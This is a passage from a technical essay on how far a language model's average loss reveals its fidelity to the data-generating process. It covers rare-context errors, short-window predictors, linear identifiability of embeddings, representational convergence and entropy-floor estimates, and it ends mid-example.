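| Probability given to the certain symbol | Loss in that context (bits) | Excess loss if this happens once in 10,000 contexts (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.0007 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 0.0020 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

Low loss is therefore better evidence that a model is rarely confident and wrong than that it predicts rare cases accurately. The last row matters in practice for predictors that count what has followed each context before, because they give zero probability to any symbol they have not seen there. Neural language models usually avoid this problem, since their output layer gives every token some probability.

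An average loss can also combine kinds of text on which a model performs very differently. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared 255 transformers trained with increasing amounts of computation and found two trends that the overall loss doesn't show. With more computation, gaps in performance between academic subjects narrowed, while gaps between regional dialects of English moved in different directions depending on how many people live in each region.

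### The even process with a short window

A predictor can have a tiny excess loss and still miss the main rule of a process. In the even process, the main rule is the parity rule, which requires 1s to come in runs of even length.

Suppose a predictor sees only the last k symbols, where k is even, and gives the correct probabilities given those symbols. Its predictions are perfect unless all k symbols are 1s. From either hidden state, a run of k 1s requires k/2 fair coin tosses to each produce a 1, and the other k/2 symbols are certain to be 1s. So all k symbols are 1s with probability 2^(−k/2).

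An even number of 1s returns the generator to the state it started in. After such a window, the predictor's best beliefs are therefore the long-run shares, 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Its average loss is then the same as if it lumped the two states together, 0.9183 bits instead of 0.6667. The difference is about 0.252 bits, which gives

excess loss = 0.252 × 2^(−k/2) bits per symbol.

| Window length k | How often the window is all 1s | Excess loss (bits) |
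|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 1 in 4 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.0002 |

After twenty 1s, the predictor with the longest window gives 0 a probability of 1/3, when the true probability is either 1/2 or zero. It doesn't represent the parity rule for longer runs, so it treats a run of exactly twenty-one 1s as possible, although the process cannot produce one. Yet its loss is only 0.0002 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that has learned the rule.

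### A general bound for short windows

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that short windows work well on average for a very large class of processes. Let I be the number of bits by which knowing the whole past reduces uncertainty about the whole future. The best predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols has an average loss at most I/ℓ bits higher than that of a predictor that sees the entire past and knows the true probabilities. So a window of I/ε symbols is enough to keep the average excess loss within ε bits.

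The proof starts with a predictor that has an empty window and adds each new symbol to it. If it predicts a symbol worse than a predictor with access to the whole past, that symbol carries information about the part of the past outside the window. The symbol then enters the window and improves later predictions. The excess loss at each step equals the information gained, which totals at most I bits over all steps, so the average excess loss over ℓ steps is at most I/ℓ. A predictor that always has the last ℓ symbols has at least as much information at every step, so its average excess loss is no higher.

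A shorter argument works when the statistics of the process don't change over time. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* adds up the excess losses of windows of every length, starting at zero, and calls the total the excess entropy. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) notes that this total is exactly I, the information that the past shares with the future. For the even process, the sum begins 0.252 + 0.208 + 0.126 + 0.104 and converges to 0.918 bits. Because the excess losses add up to I and a longer window never does worse than a shorter one, only the few shortest windows can have a large excess loss.

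For example, suppose a generator has 1,024 hidden states. The past affects the future only through the current state, which takes at most 10 bits to specify, so I is at most 10 bits. A window of 100 symbols comes within 0.1 bits of the optimum, and a window of 1,000 comes within 0.01 bits.

The bound doesn't depend on how long the generator's memory lasts. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a generator that repeats one fixed string of bits forever, so that every symbol depends on symbols arbitrarily far back. If the string is 1,024 random bits, any thirty consecutive bits almost certainly identify the position in it, so prediction is perfect from then on.

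The theorem is more surprising because perfect prediction can take more than I bits of memory, as it does for the golden mean process. Sharan and colleagues cite cases in which it takes exponentially more, so near-perfect prediction can be far easier than perfect prediction. The bound can be loose. For the even process with a ten-symbol window, the bound on the excess loss is 0.092 bits, while the actual excess loss is 0.008 bits. But Sharan and colleagues also prove that, for some generators, no predictor can get close to the best loss with a much shorter window than the theorem gives.

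The theorem doesn't show that a short window would be enough for language, for two reasons. First, it is about the best window predictor, which may be enormous. With two symbols and a window of 100, a full table of predictions has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. Second, nobody knows I for text. The two halves of a long novel might share thousands of bits in names, events and style. If I were 1,000 bits, the window would need to be 100,000 symbols long for the theorem to guarantee an excess loss of at most 0.01 bits. For some processes the sum of excess losses has no finite limit, and then the theorem gives no guarantee.

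Sharan and colleagues read their result partly as a criticism of average loss. A predictor that sees only short passages can do well on average, even though no single short passage contains the main message of a story. They mention *Sunspring*, a short film scripted by an early neural network, in which most sentences make sense but there is no overall plot. They suggest scoring models only at selected points, or giving more credit for less common words, but they suspect that similar theorems may hold for some of these scores.

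### How much memory a low loss requires

Storing a window of recent symbols uses memory inefficiently. For the even process, the last ten symbols take about 7.6 bits on average, even with the best compression. Storing which of the two causal states the process is in takes only 0.918 bits and allows perfect prediction. So a cruder model isn't always smaller, and a predictor with limited memory would do better to store something other than a window.

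Predictive rate-distortion theory describes the best possible trade between memory and prediction. The rate is the number of bits a predictor keeps about the past. The distortion is how much information about the future it loses by keeping only those bits. In *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, Marzen and Crutchfield write it as

distortion of memory R = I − (information that R shares with the future).

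Distortion ranges from I for a predictor that remembers nothing to zero for one that keeps the causal states. The lowest distortion that any memory can reach at each rate in between traces a curve. Distortion covers the whole future, while excess loss covers only the next symbol. For the ten-symbol window on the even process, the distortion is 0.029 bits and the excess loss is 0.008 bits.

The curve usually falls fastest at the start, so the first small amounts of memory improve prediction the most. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* (2014) illustrates this with the tent map, a simple chaotic equation whose output is converted into a string of symbols. The resulting process has four causal states. As the allowed memory grew, the best predictor came to represent them one at a time, starting with the state that was most informative about the future, which was not the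 state in which the next symbol was easiest to guess. A predictor with limited memory can therefore represent a process correctly but incompletely, leaving out the parts that help least with prediction.

Marzen and Crutchfield apply the same idea to processes with infinitely many causal states, for which perfect prediction can require unlimited memory. They divide the space of belief states into small cubes and let the predictor remember only which cube its belief falls in. Nearby beliefs lead to similar predictions, so smaller cubes mean less distortion. The number of cubes needed depends on the fractal dimension of the set of beliefs, a measure of how densely the set fills the space around it. In one example with three hidden states, the dimension is about 1.8. Once the cubes are small, cutting the distortion to a tenth takes at most about 10^1.8, or 63, times as many of them, which adds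 at most about 6 bits of memory. With windows, the corresponding exponent has no upper limit, even for generators with few states.

For the simple nonunifilar source, distinguishing between long runs of 0s improves prediction very little. The perfect predictor counts the 0s since the last 1, however many there are, so it has infinitely many states. A cruder predictor that stops counting at four has only five. In its last state, which covers every count of four or more, it gives 1 a probability of 5/12, while the true probability climbs from 2/5 toward 1/2 as the run continues. Its excess loss is 0.00016 bits per symbol.

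Whether that makes it a bad model depends on its purpose. Shalizi and Crutchfield discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that emergent phenomena are patterns that make a description much simpler and only slightly less accurate. Thermodynamics leaves out the positions of individual molecules, and few people would call it a failed model of a gas. The five-state counter is a good summary in the same sense. The twenty-symbol window is harder to defend because it is more complicated than the rule it fails to capture.

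### The argument that the last bits are the deepest

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, the writer Gwern argued that the missing structure can be important even if learning it would reduce loss only slightly. He wrote that "the last bits are deepest," meaning that the final small reductions in loss require the most of what people think of as intelligence.

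The essay follows a model through training. At first, it needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning letter frequencies reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words reduces it to 3 or 4. By about 2 bits, its sentences have started to make sense. After that, the remaining errors are rare and add very little to the average loss. In Gwern's example, Janelle eats ice cream "because she likes sweet things." A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random loses 1 bit on a sentence of about 70 characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character. He estimates that errors such as calling a character dead ten sentences after calling him alive add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. At the time, he estimated that people could predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and that the best models were more than 0.4 bits worse. In his view, that gap contained everything the models still lacked,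 including causal reasoning and common sense.

This is the rare-context calculation in reverse. It gives a good reason to expect that a model at the lowest possible loss has no such errors left, provided the data contain enough cases that those errors would affect. It doesn't show that each small improvement comes from deeper understanding. On the even process, a predictor with a twenty-symbol window can halve its excess loss either by learning the parity rule for part of the remaining cases or by extending its window to 22 symbols, and we can't tell from the loss alone which it did. Similarly, a language model could lower its loss by memorizing more names and quotations.

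Gwern had much the same doubt, writing that the argument had never convinced him before GPT-3 because a model might use all its capacity on surface patterns, or need more text than exists to learn the subtle ones. He was persuaded because GPT-3 had gained new abilities as its loss fell. That is evidence about a particular range of losses and does not follow from information theory.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) accepted that perfect prediction of text would require a large fraction of all human abilities, but disagreed about how quickly models would gain them. The post suggested that most of the important abilities might appear only with a final reduction in loss too small for a test set to distinguish from sampling noise, so decades of steady improvement in loss might bring few of them. Later models have gained many abilities that GPT-3 lacked,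 partly through further kinds of training, so the most extreme version of this worry looks wrong. But nost was right that the argument about the last bits leaves out how abilities are spread along the loss curve.

### What late reductions in loss have bought

A cruder model may come close to the best loss because models learn common things first and rare things later. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge in order of how often they are useful. If those frequencies follow a power law, so does the loss. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, similarly attributes the smooth decline in loss to increasingly rare features in natural data rather than to anything special about neural networks.

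Suppose that the nth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to n^(−1.5), and that lacking a skill adds the same loss each time it is needed, whichever skill it is. The excess loss after learning the n most common skills is then roughly proportional to 1/√n. Going from 100 skills to 400 halves the excess loss, and going from 400 to 1,600 halves it again. The second reduction is half as large as the first but brings 1,200 new skills instead of 300. In this model, later reductions in loss therefore bring more skills per bit. Those skills are rarer but not necessarily deeper, since a fact about an obscure village is also rare.

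Recent experiments generally find that models with lower loss do better on other tasks. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data. On a plot of performance against loss on held-out text, all the models fell on a single curve. Some of this agreement is expected, because the paper scored the harder tasks, including math and programming, by the probability a model gave to the correct answer, which is itself a kind of loss. But the pattern also held for accuracy on tests of reading and common sense.

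*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studied models trained on records of games between humans and then tested on puzzles. For each model size, more pre-training kept improving puzzle scores. Models that scored higher before further training on puzzles also scored higher after it. Performance can also improve smoothly with the training budget. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tasks when the ratio of training tokens to model size was fixed.

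The relationship between loss and accuracy is weaker among individual models with similar losses. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every method that lowered the loss also raised average accuracy above the baseline of 41 percent, but the models ranked differently by loss than by accuracy. The researchers considered individual test scores too noisy for fine comparisons, so the mismatch alone is weak evidence that models with equal losses really differ.

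*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Weight decay is a training setting that keeps a network's internal numbers small. The researchers varied it during pre-training, then trained the models further on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pre-training loss usually ended up better, but in three of the five groups of models, some with lower loss ended up worse. The setting that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best final model.

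*Nexus* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Each training step changes the network to lower its loss on the training data, and helps with another task only to the extent that it also lowers the loss on that task. Two models can therefore reach the same pre-training loss through different steps, with one learning more that is useful for other tasks. The derivation assumes an idealized form of training, so it shows how the differences could arise but doesn't prove that this is always the cause.

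Further reductions in loss can make a model worse at less common cases. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) trained models to find paths through two kinds of graph, one of which was more common in the data. The models couldn't fit both perfectly. In the second half of training, the loss kept falling because the models got better at the common kind, but this made them less likely to produce correct paths for the rare kind. They lost structure that they had already partly learned.

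These experiments involve models at ordinary levels of loss, and nobody knows exactly how far those levels are from the entropy rate of text. They can't settle what a model would learn in the last fraction of a bit, but they do suggest looking at more than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast a language model's accuracy on other tasks from that model's earlier scores and the probabilities it gave to individual tokens, and concluded that averaging the loss throws away information that helps with the forecast. Two models with the same loss can be wrong about different tokens, and which tokens they get wrong helps determine what else they can do.

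## Whether matching predictions means matching internal representations

In a class of models that includes most language models, two models that give exactly the same probabilities in every context must also have the same last-layer representations, up to a simple transformation. This guarantee does not hold when the predictions are only nearly equal. It also does not cover the computation in earlier layers, so two models with identical predictions might still encode the information behind them differently.

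### When equal predictions determine the embeddings

Most language models turn their internal activity into probabilities in the same way. The network reduces the context c to a list of M numbers, the context embedding f(c). Each token y also has a list of M numbers, its output embedding g(y). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the token's score, f(c) · g(y). The model's probabilities are then

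Q(y|c) = exp(f(c) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(c) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. As Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out, the formula also covers many image classifiers, with class labels in place of tokens.

To see what the probabilities reveal about the embeddings, choose one token y₀ as a reference. The sum in the denominator cancels when we divide one probability by another, so

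ln [Q(y|c) / Q(y₀|c)] = f(c) · [g(y) − g(y₀)].

If the differences g(y) − g(y₀) between M other tokens and the reference are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, they give M equations for the M unknown numbers in f(c). The probabilities and the output embeddings together therefore determine the context embedding. A second model with the same probabilities has the same left-hand sides, so its context embeddings must equal the first model's multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every context.

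For example, suppose M is 2 and a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in some context. If the tokens' output embeddings are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the context embedding has to be (ln 2.5, ln 1.5), or about (0.92, 0.41). A second model might use (2, 0) as the second token's output embedding and keep the other two the same. To give the same probabilities, it has to halve the first number in every context embedding, so this one becomes (0.46, 0.41).

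Under this result, which researchers call linear identifiability, two models with exactly equal predictions have context embeddings that differ only by an invertible linear map. This map can rotate, stretch or skew the embeddings without losing information. The output embeddings differ by a matching map that cancels the first one in every score.

The theorem's diversity condition requires that the differences between output embeddings span all M dimensions, and that the differences between context embeddings do too. If the output embeddings of a three-dimensional model all lay in one plane, moving a context embedding at right angles to that plane would not change any probability. Two models could then make the same predictions even if their context embeddings differed arbitrarily in that direction.

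Spanning M dimensions takes at least M + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and Nielsen and colleagues put its embedding dimension on the order of thousands, so it has far more tokens than required. A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee the condition, but the output embeddings would have to line up in an unusual way to violate it. *All or None* (2024) relaxes both this condition and the requirement that the two models have the same number of dimensions, by accepting a looser kind of equivalence between them.

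Linear identifiability matters for the linear probes that researchers use to look for belief states. If a linear probe can read a quantity from one model's last embedding, another can read it from the other model's, because it can first undo the linear map between the two embeddings. The transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand predicts RRXOR perfectly without storing belief states in a linearly readable form. This is consistent with linear identifiability because RRXOR has only two tokens, and with two tokens the diversity condition can hold only for one-dimensional embeddings.

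### Why nearly equal predictions are not enough

Trained models almost never make identical predictions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models of this class can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them while their embeddings are far from linearly related.

In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the first model's output embeddings for five labels lie around a circle in the order A, B, C, D, E, and each context embedding points straight at its correct label. The second model reorders the labels to A, D, B, E, C and moves each context embedding along with its label. Both models always assign the highest probability to the same label. But no two labels that are neighbors in the first model are neighbors in the second, and if the labels are equally common, the linear correlation between the two sets of context embeddings is exactly zero.

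The models still disagree about the less likely labels, since each gives more probability to the neighbors of the correct label. Lengthening all the output embeddings makes this disagreement negligible. If the context embeddings have length 1, lengthening the output embeddings from 3 to 18 reduces the probability of each neighboring label from about 0.1 to about four in a million. The context embeddings stay the same, so they differ between the models as much as before.

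Nielsen and colleagues measured this for two models built in the same way. The mean canonical correlation in the table below is 1 when two sets of embeddings are linear transformations of each other and close to 0 when they have no linear relationship. The last column gives an alternative distance between the models' predictions, which the researchers designed for this purpose.

| Length of output embeddings | KL divergence (nats) | Mean canonical correlation | Alternative distance |
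|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.3175 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

The KL divergence weights each outcome by its probability, so errors on unlikely outcomes barely affect it. The embeddings depend on the logarithms of the probabilities, where unlikely outcomes count as much as likely ones. If a classifier gives "cat" nearly all the probability for a picture, ranking "spaceship" above "dog" barely raises its loss but changes where it places cats relative to dogs. The same could happen in language models, since most of the vocabulary is implausible in any given context.

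Therefore, if each input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different embeddings. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

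This looks like the construction in the proof, but the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 nats, so their predictions were very different. The experiment shows that models with nearly equal losses can have different representations, which is a weaker result than the theorem. Ten classes in two dimensions are also much more crowded than a language model's embeddings.

### Distances that do constrain the embeddings

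The alternative distance in the table measures how much the differences between the two models' rescaled log probabilities vary across inputs and labels. Nielsen and colleagues proved that if this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the embeddings is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. That measure is at most about 1 for the unrelated models in the table, so the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), or 0.0005 for a model with 1,000 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for the bound to apply.

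They also trained small networks to classify points in a plane, with 20 random starts for each width from 16 to 256, and kept those with more than 90 percent accuracy. The wider networks were closer to one another by the new distance and had more similar embeddings. This suggests that training larger networks may favor similar solutions, even though low loss alone doesn't require the solutions to be similar.

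A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler distance. Logits are the scores that a model turns into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every score in a context doesn't change the probabilities, so the paper first shifts the scores to average zero in each context. The squared logit distance is then the sum of the squared differences between two models' scores, averaged over contexts. A small logit distance does guarantee that the embeddings are close to linearly related.

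KL divergence limits the logit distance only if neither model ever gives any outcome a probability below some floor τ. In that case,

squared logit distance ≤ [4(ln τ)² / τ] × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats would then limit the squared distance to 234,000 at best, a bound so loose that we can infer practically nothing about the embeddings from it.

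The follow-up also tested whether the problem arises in distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The teacher had learned to classify pictures of birds and to represent an attribute of each picture, such as the bird's crest color, in a linearly readable form. The students learned to match the teacher's class predictions by minimizing either KL divergence or one of two versions of the logit distance.

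| Model | Bird class accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

With 33 possible attributes, guessing would be right about 3 percent of the time. The first student classified birds as well as its teacher but had lost almost all of the attribute information that a linear probe could recover. However, the students trained on logits also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher, so part of their advantage may come from matching its predictions better by any measure. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the experiment on language models. They also note that models trained on ordinary log loss often do have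 linearly similar representations, and suggest that something else, such as the early phase of training, may be responsible.

### The same answers from different algorithms

These theorems concern only the last embeddings before the output. Two models could have identical last embeddings but compute them by different procedures, and the difference might show up only on inputs new to both.

A network that reads a string of bits and reports whether the number of 1s is odd or even could find the answer in at least three ways. It could go through the string one bit at a time and switch its answer at every 1. It could work out the answer for pairs of bits, then combine pairs into fours, fours into eights, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 bits. Or it could add up all the 1s at once and look up in a table whether the total is even. All three methods give the same answers on short strings,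 but the last fails when the total is larger than any in the table.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues studied such shortcuts for finite-state machines, which update an internal state with each new symbol. According to the summary in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), a transformer can simulate any such machine with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. For a large class of these machines, called solvable, it needs only a fixed number of layers, though the layers have to be wider. So a transformer can reproduce a step-by-step process perfectly, up to a given length, without carrying out the steps.

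The same paper mentions work from 2026 on shortcuts in modular addition, the kind of addition used on clock faces. These shortcuts use the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a problem into smaller ones. To add 7 and 8 on a 12-hour clock, a network could keep only the remainders of the sum after division by 3 and by 4, which are 0 and 3. The only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 3, the correct answer. This method works for any sum on a 12-hour clock, so a shortcut isn't always a crude approximation.

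In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues reported that language models did arithmetic largely by combining many simple rules. For example, some neurons respond when the answer falls in a certain range. Each rule narrows the answer down only loosely, but enough of them together can identify it. Such a model can be highly accurate on familiar sums without containing anything that resembles the method taught in school.

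Training can also produce the general method. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) followed recurrent networks as they learned the odd-or-even task, and found a sudden transition after which the networks gave correct answers on strings of any length. It found similar results on tasks defined by randomly generated finite-state machines. On the odd-or-even task, transformers have handled strings somewhat longer than those in training, but not strings of any length. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so a correct rule carries over to longer strings more easily.

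What a transformer learns also depends on its training data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) concludes that transformers learn a general method for deciding whether two points in a network are connected only if they train on suitable examples, and otherwise rely on shortcuts. It also cites an experiment with shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Language models tended to decode a message into a probable sentence even when the correct answer was an improbable one. Most messages people write are fairly probable sentences, so this tendency would rarely make a model's predictions much worse on ordinary text.

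Models trained on similar tasks can learn different mechanisms. *Spectral Journey* (2025) found that a transformer trained to find shortest paths relied on distances between embeddings, whereas a model in earlier work, trained to find paths through binary trees, repeated a procedure layer by layer. This comparison shows that researchers can't infer a model's mechanism from the kind of problem it solves. Because both the tasks and the networks differed, it can't show that equal predictions came from different algorithms.

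### Do better models converge?

There is also evidence for convergence. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. The hypothesis relies on an idea like Sutskever's, that images and text are both projections of one underlying world. If it is right, the differences in representation that the theorems allow may matter little in practice, because good models will represent the world in much the same way.

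Huh and colleagues tested whether vision models and language models represent things similarly by giving pictures to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models. For each of 1,024 picture-caption pairs, they found the 10 other pictures that the vision model represented most like that picture and the 10 other captions that the language model represented most like that caption, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

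*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more data. With 1,024 pairs, one vision model and one language model shared 13.5 percent of their 10 nearest neighbors, compared with about 1 percent by chance. With 15 million pairs, they shared 0.8 percent. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so their nearest neighbors no longer match.

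When the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbors, agreement stayed stable regardless of the collection's size. They concluded that vision and language models agree about broad categories but organize the details differently. They also found that agreement improves with better language models, but that this improvement levels off for recent models.

One objection is that the drop partly reflects a change in what the test measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding data while keeping 10 neighbors makes the test compare finer distinctions, so a lower score doesn't mean that the models agree less at the original scale. But agreement between two models of the same modality held up as the collection grew, so it is possible to pass the finer test that models of different modalities fail.

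Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. Wider models have more dimensions in which chance similarities can arise, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, recomputed the best score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffled pairs usually reach.

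The correlation between language ability and centered kernel alignment, a score that compares all the pairwise similarities at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbor matching, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry. Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about overall geometry and consider the question open. They found that correcting the best score over all layers can itself reverse a trend, and that the trend did not reverse when they compared the middle or last layers instead.

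*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) claims that some large-scale structure does converge. It compares minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using links of the shortest possible total length. Shi and colleagues answer that such a tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In the pairs of models they studied, these links made up about 88 percent of the links two trees shared, so comparing trees mostly repeats the earlier comparison of nearest neighbors.

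None of these tests measures quite what linear identifiability guarantees. Suppose that three context embeddings lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second is the nearest neighbor of the first. Tripling the first coordinate moves the second to (3, 0), so the third becomes the nearest neighbor of the first. With a matching change to the output embeddings, the predictions do not change. Two models can therefore be equivalent by the theorem and still fail a nearest-neighbor test.

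Shi and colleagues show how training can determine which of these equivalent versions a network learns. In a simple linear network that compresses and reconstructs its input, the random starting values determine how much the network stretches each direction. Weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, removes this difference between runs, but more data doesn't. Experiments on that network support the theory, but several of its predictions failed on trained networks that don't meet its assumptions.

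The choice of test can determine whether two models' representations count as matching. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that we can't assess the convergence claim without first specifying which differences between representations to ignore. If the test allows any linear map, two unrelated models can match perfectly on a small sample, because with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 dimensions some map nearly always fits every point. If the test requires identical distances, hardly any pair of models could pass.

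Even clear evidence that models converge would leave open what they converge to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on its target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the idea that models converge on reality itself, and suggests more modestly that they converge on the statistical structure of whatever generates their observations. Models trained on similar data could agree because they learned the same facts about the world, or because their data share the same errors and omissions.

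## Random data, small samples and limited computation

For a weighted coin or the even process, we can calculate the lowest possible loss and measure how far a model is from it, but nobody can do this for text. If a language model's loss is 2 nats per token, part of it may come from randomness that no predictor could remove. The rest may come from the model having too little data to find the right probabilities, or too little computation to work out what the data imply.

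### The floor under the loss

A perfect model of a fair coin has an average loss of 1 bit per toss. If another coin lands heads 99 percent of the time, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.8 is badly wrong, but its average loss is only 0.342 bits per toss. A perfect model of that coin would have an average loss of 0.081 bits. So we can't judge a model's fidelity from its raw loss unless we know the entropy of the data, which is the lowest average loss any model can achieve. Likewise, a language model may have a lower loss on legal boilerplate than on poetry only because boilerplate is more repetitive.

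Researchers estimate the floor for text by training many models of different sizes and extrapolating. The usual formula, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* to compare kinds of data, has the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers choose to fit the measured losses. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink toward zero and leave E, the estimated floor.

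Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) and put E at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data from the paper's figures, fitted the formula again in "Chinchilla Scaling" (2024), and got 1.82. If a token averages four characters, these figures are equivalent to about 0.61 and 0.66 bits per character. The two fits give similar losses for Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained to test its results, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. But they disagree about how much of that loss is avoidable:

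| Fit | Estimated floor (nats) | Predicted loss (nats) | Estimated excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 0.16 |

Raising the floor by less than 8 percent reduced the estimated excess loss by more than a third. By Pinsker's inequality, the average error in the model's probabilities is at most 0.35 under the first estimate and 0.28 under the second, so neither estimate shows that the model was close to the true distribution.

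There is good reason to treat E as the entropy of the text if the family of models is broad enough, because their losses should then approach that entropy with enough data. E can be higher than the entropy if the models share a limitation that more parameters and data do not remove. For example, if every model of the even process could read only the last two symbols, their losses would approach 0.793 bits, and the fitted E would be near that value instead of the entropy rate of 0.667 bits. Language models have limited context windows, so a constant fitted to their losses may also be higher than the entropy rate.

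The extrapolation can also fail. Suppose each hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, from 3.0 to 2.4 to 2.1 bits. If the pattern continues, the remaining improvements add up to 0.3 bits, which puts the floor at 1.8. But if larger models learn something that none of the models in the fit could learn, the loss will fall below 1.8. E is therefore best read as a forecast of the loss at which a particular kind of model will stop improving on a particular collection of text.

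### How much data it takes to tell two models apart

Even when the floor is known, a small sample may not show which of two models is closer to it. Suppose that one model gives heads a probability of 0.50 and another gives it 0.51, and that the coin is fair. After each toss, we can compare the logarithms of the probabilities that the models gave to the result. On average, a toss favors the correct model by the KL divergence between them:

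0.5 × ln(0.5/0.51) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.49) = 0.0002 nats.

To reach 3 nats of expected evidence, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1, takes 3/0.0002 = 15,000 tosses. The number rises quickly as the models get closer:

| Wrong model's probability of heads | Tosses for 3 nats of expected evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 147 |
| 0.55 | 597 |
| 0.51 | 15,000 |
| 0.501 | 1.5 million |

These are averages, and individual experiments vary by chance. Each toss moves the evidence by about 0.02 nats in one direction or the other, so after 15,000 tosses the total has a standard deviation of about 2.4 nats. The data will still favor the wrong model in roughly one experiment in nine.

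A model can also have a misleadingly low loss on the data it trained on. A network that memorized 1,000 tosses of a fair coin would have zero loss on them, which is below the coin's entropy, but this would not help it predict the next toss. Researchers therefore measure loss on data the model did not train on.

### When a false model predicts better

With little data, a model that is wrong about the world can predict better than one with the right structure. Imagine that a fertilizer raises the height of a plant by 0.1 units on average, and that heights vary around their average with a variance of 1. One forecaster ignores the fertilizer. The other correctly assumes that it may have an effect and estimates the effect from n fertilized plants. (Both already know the average height of plants without it.)

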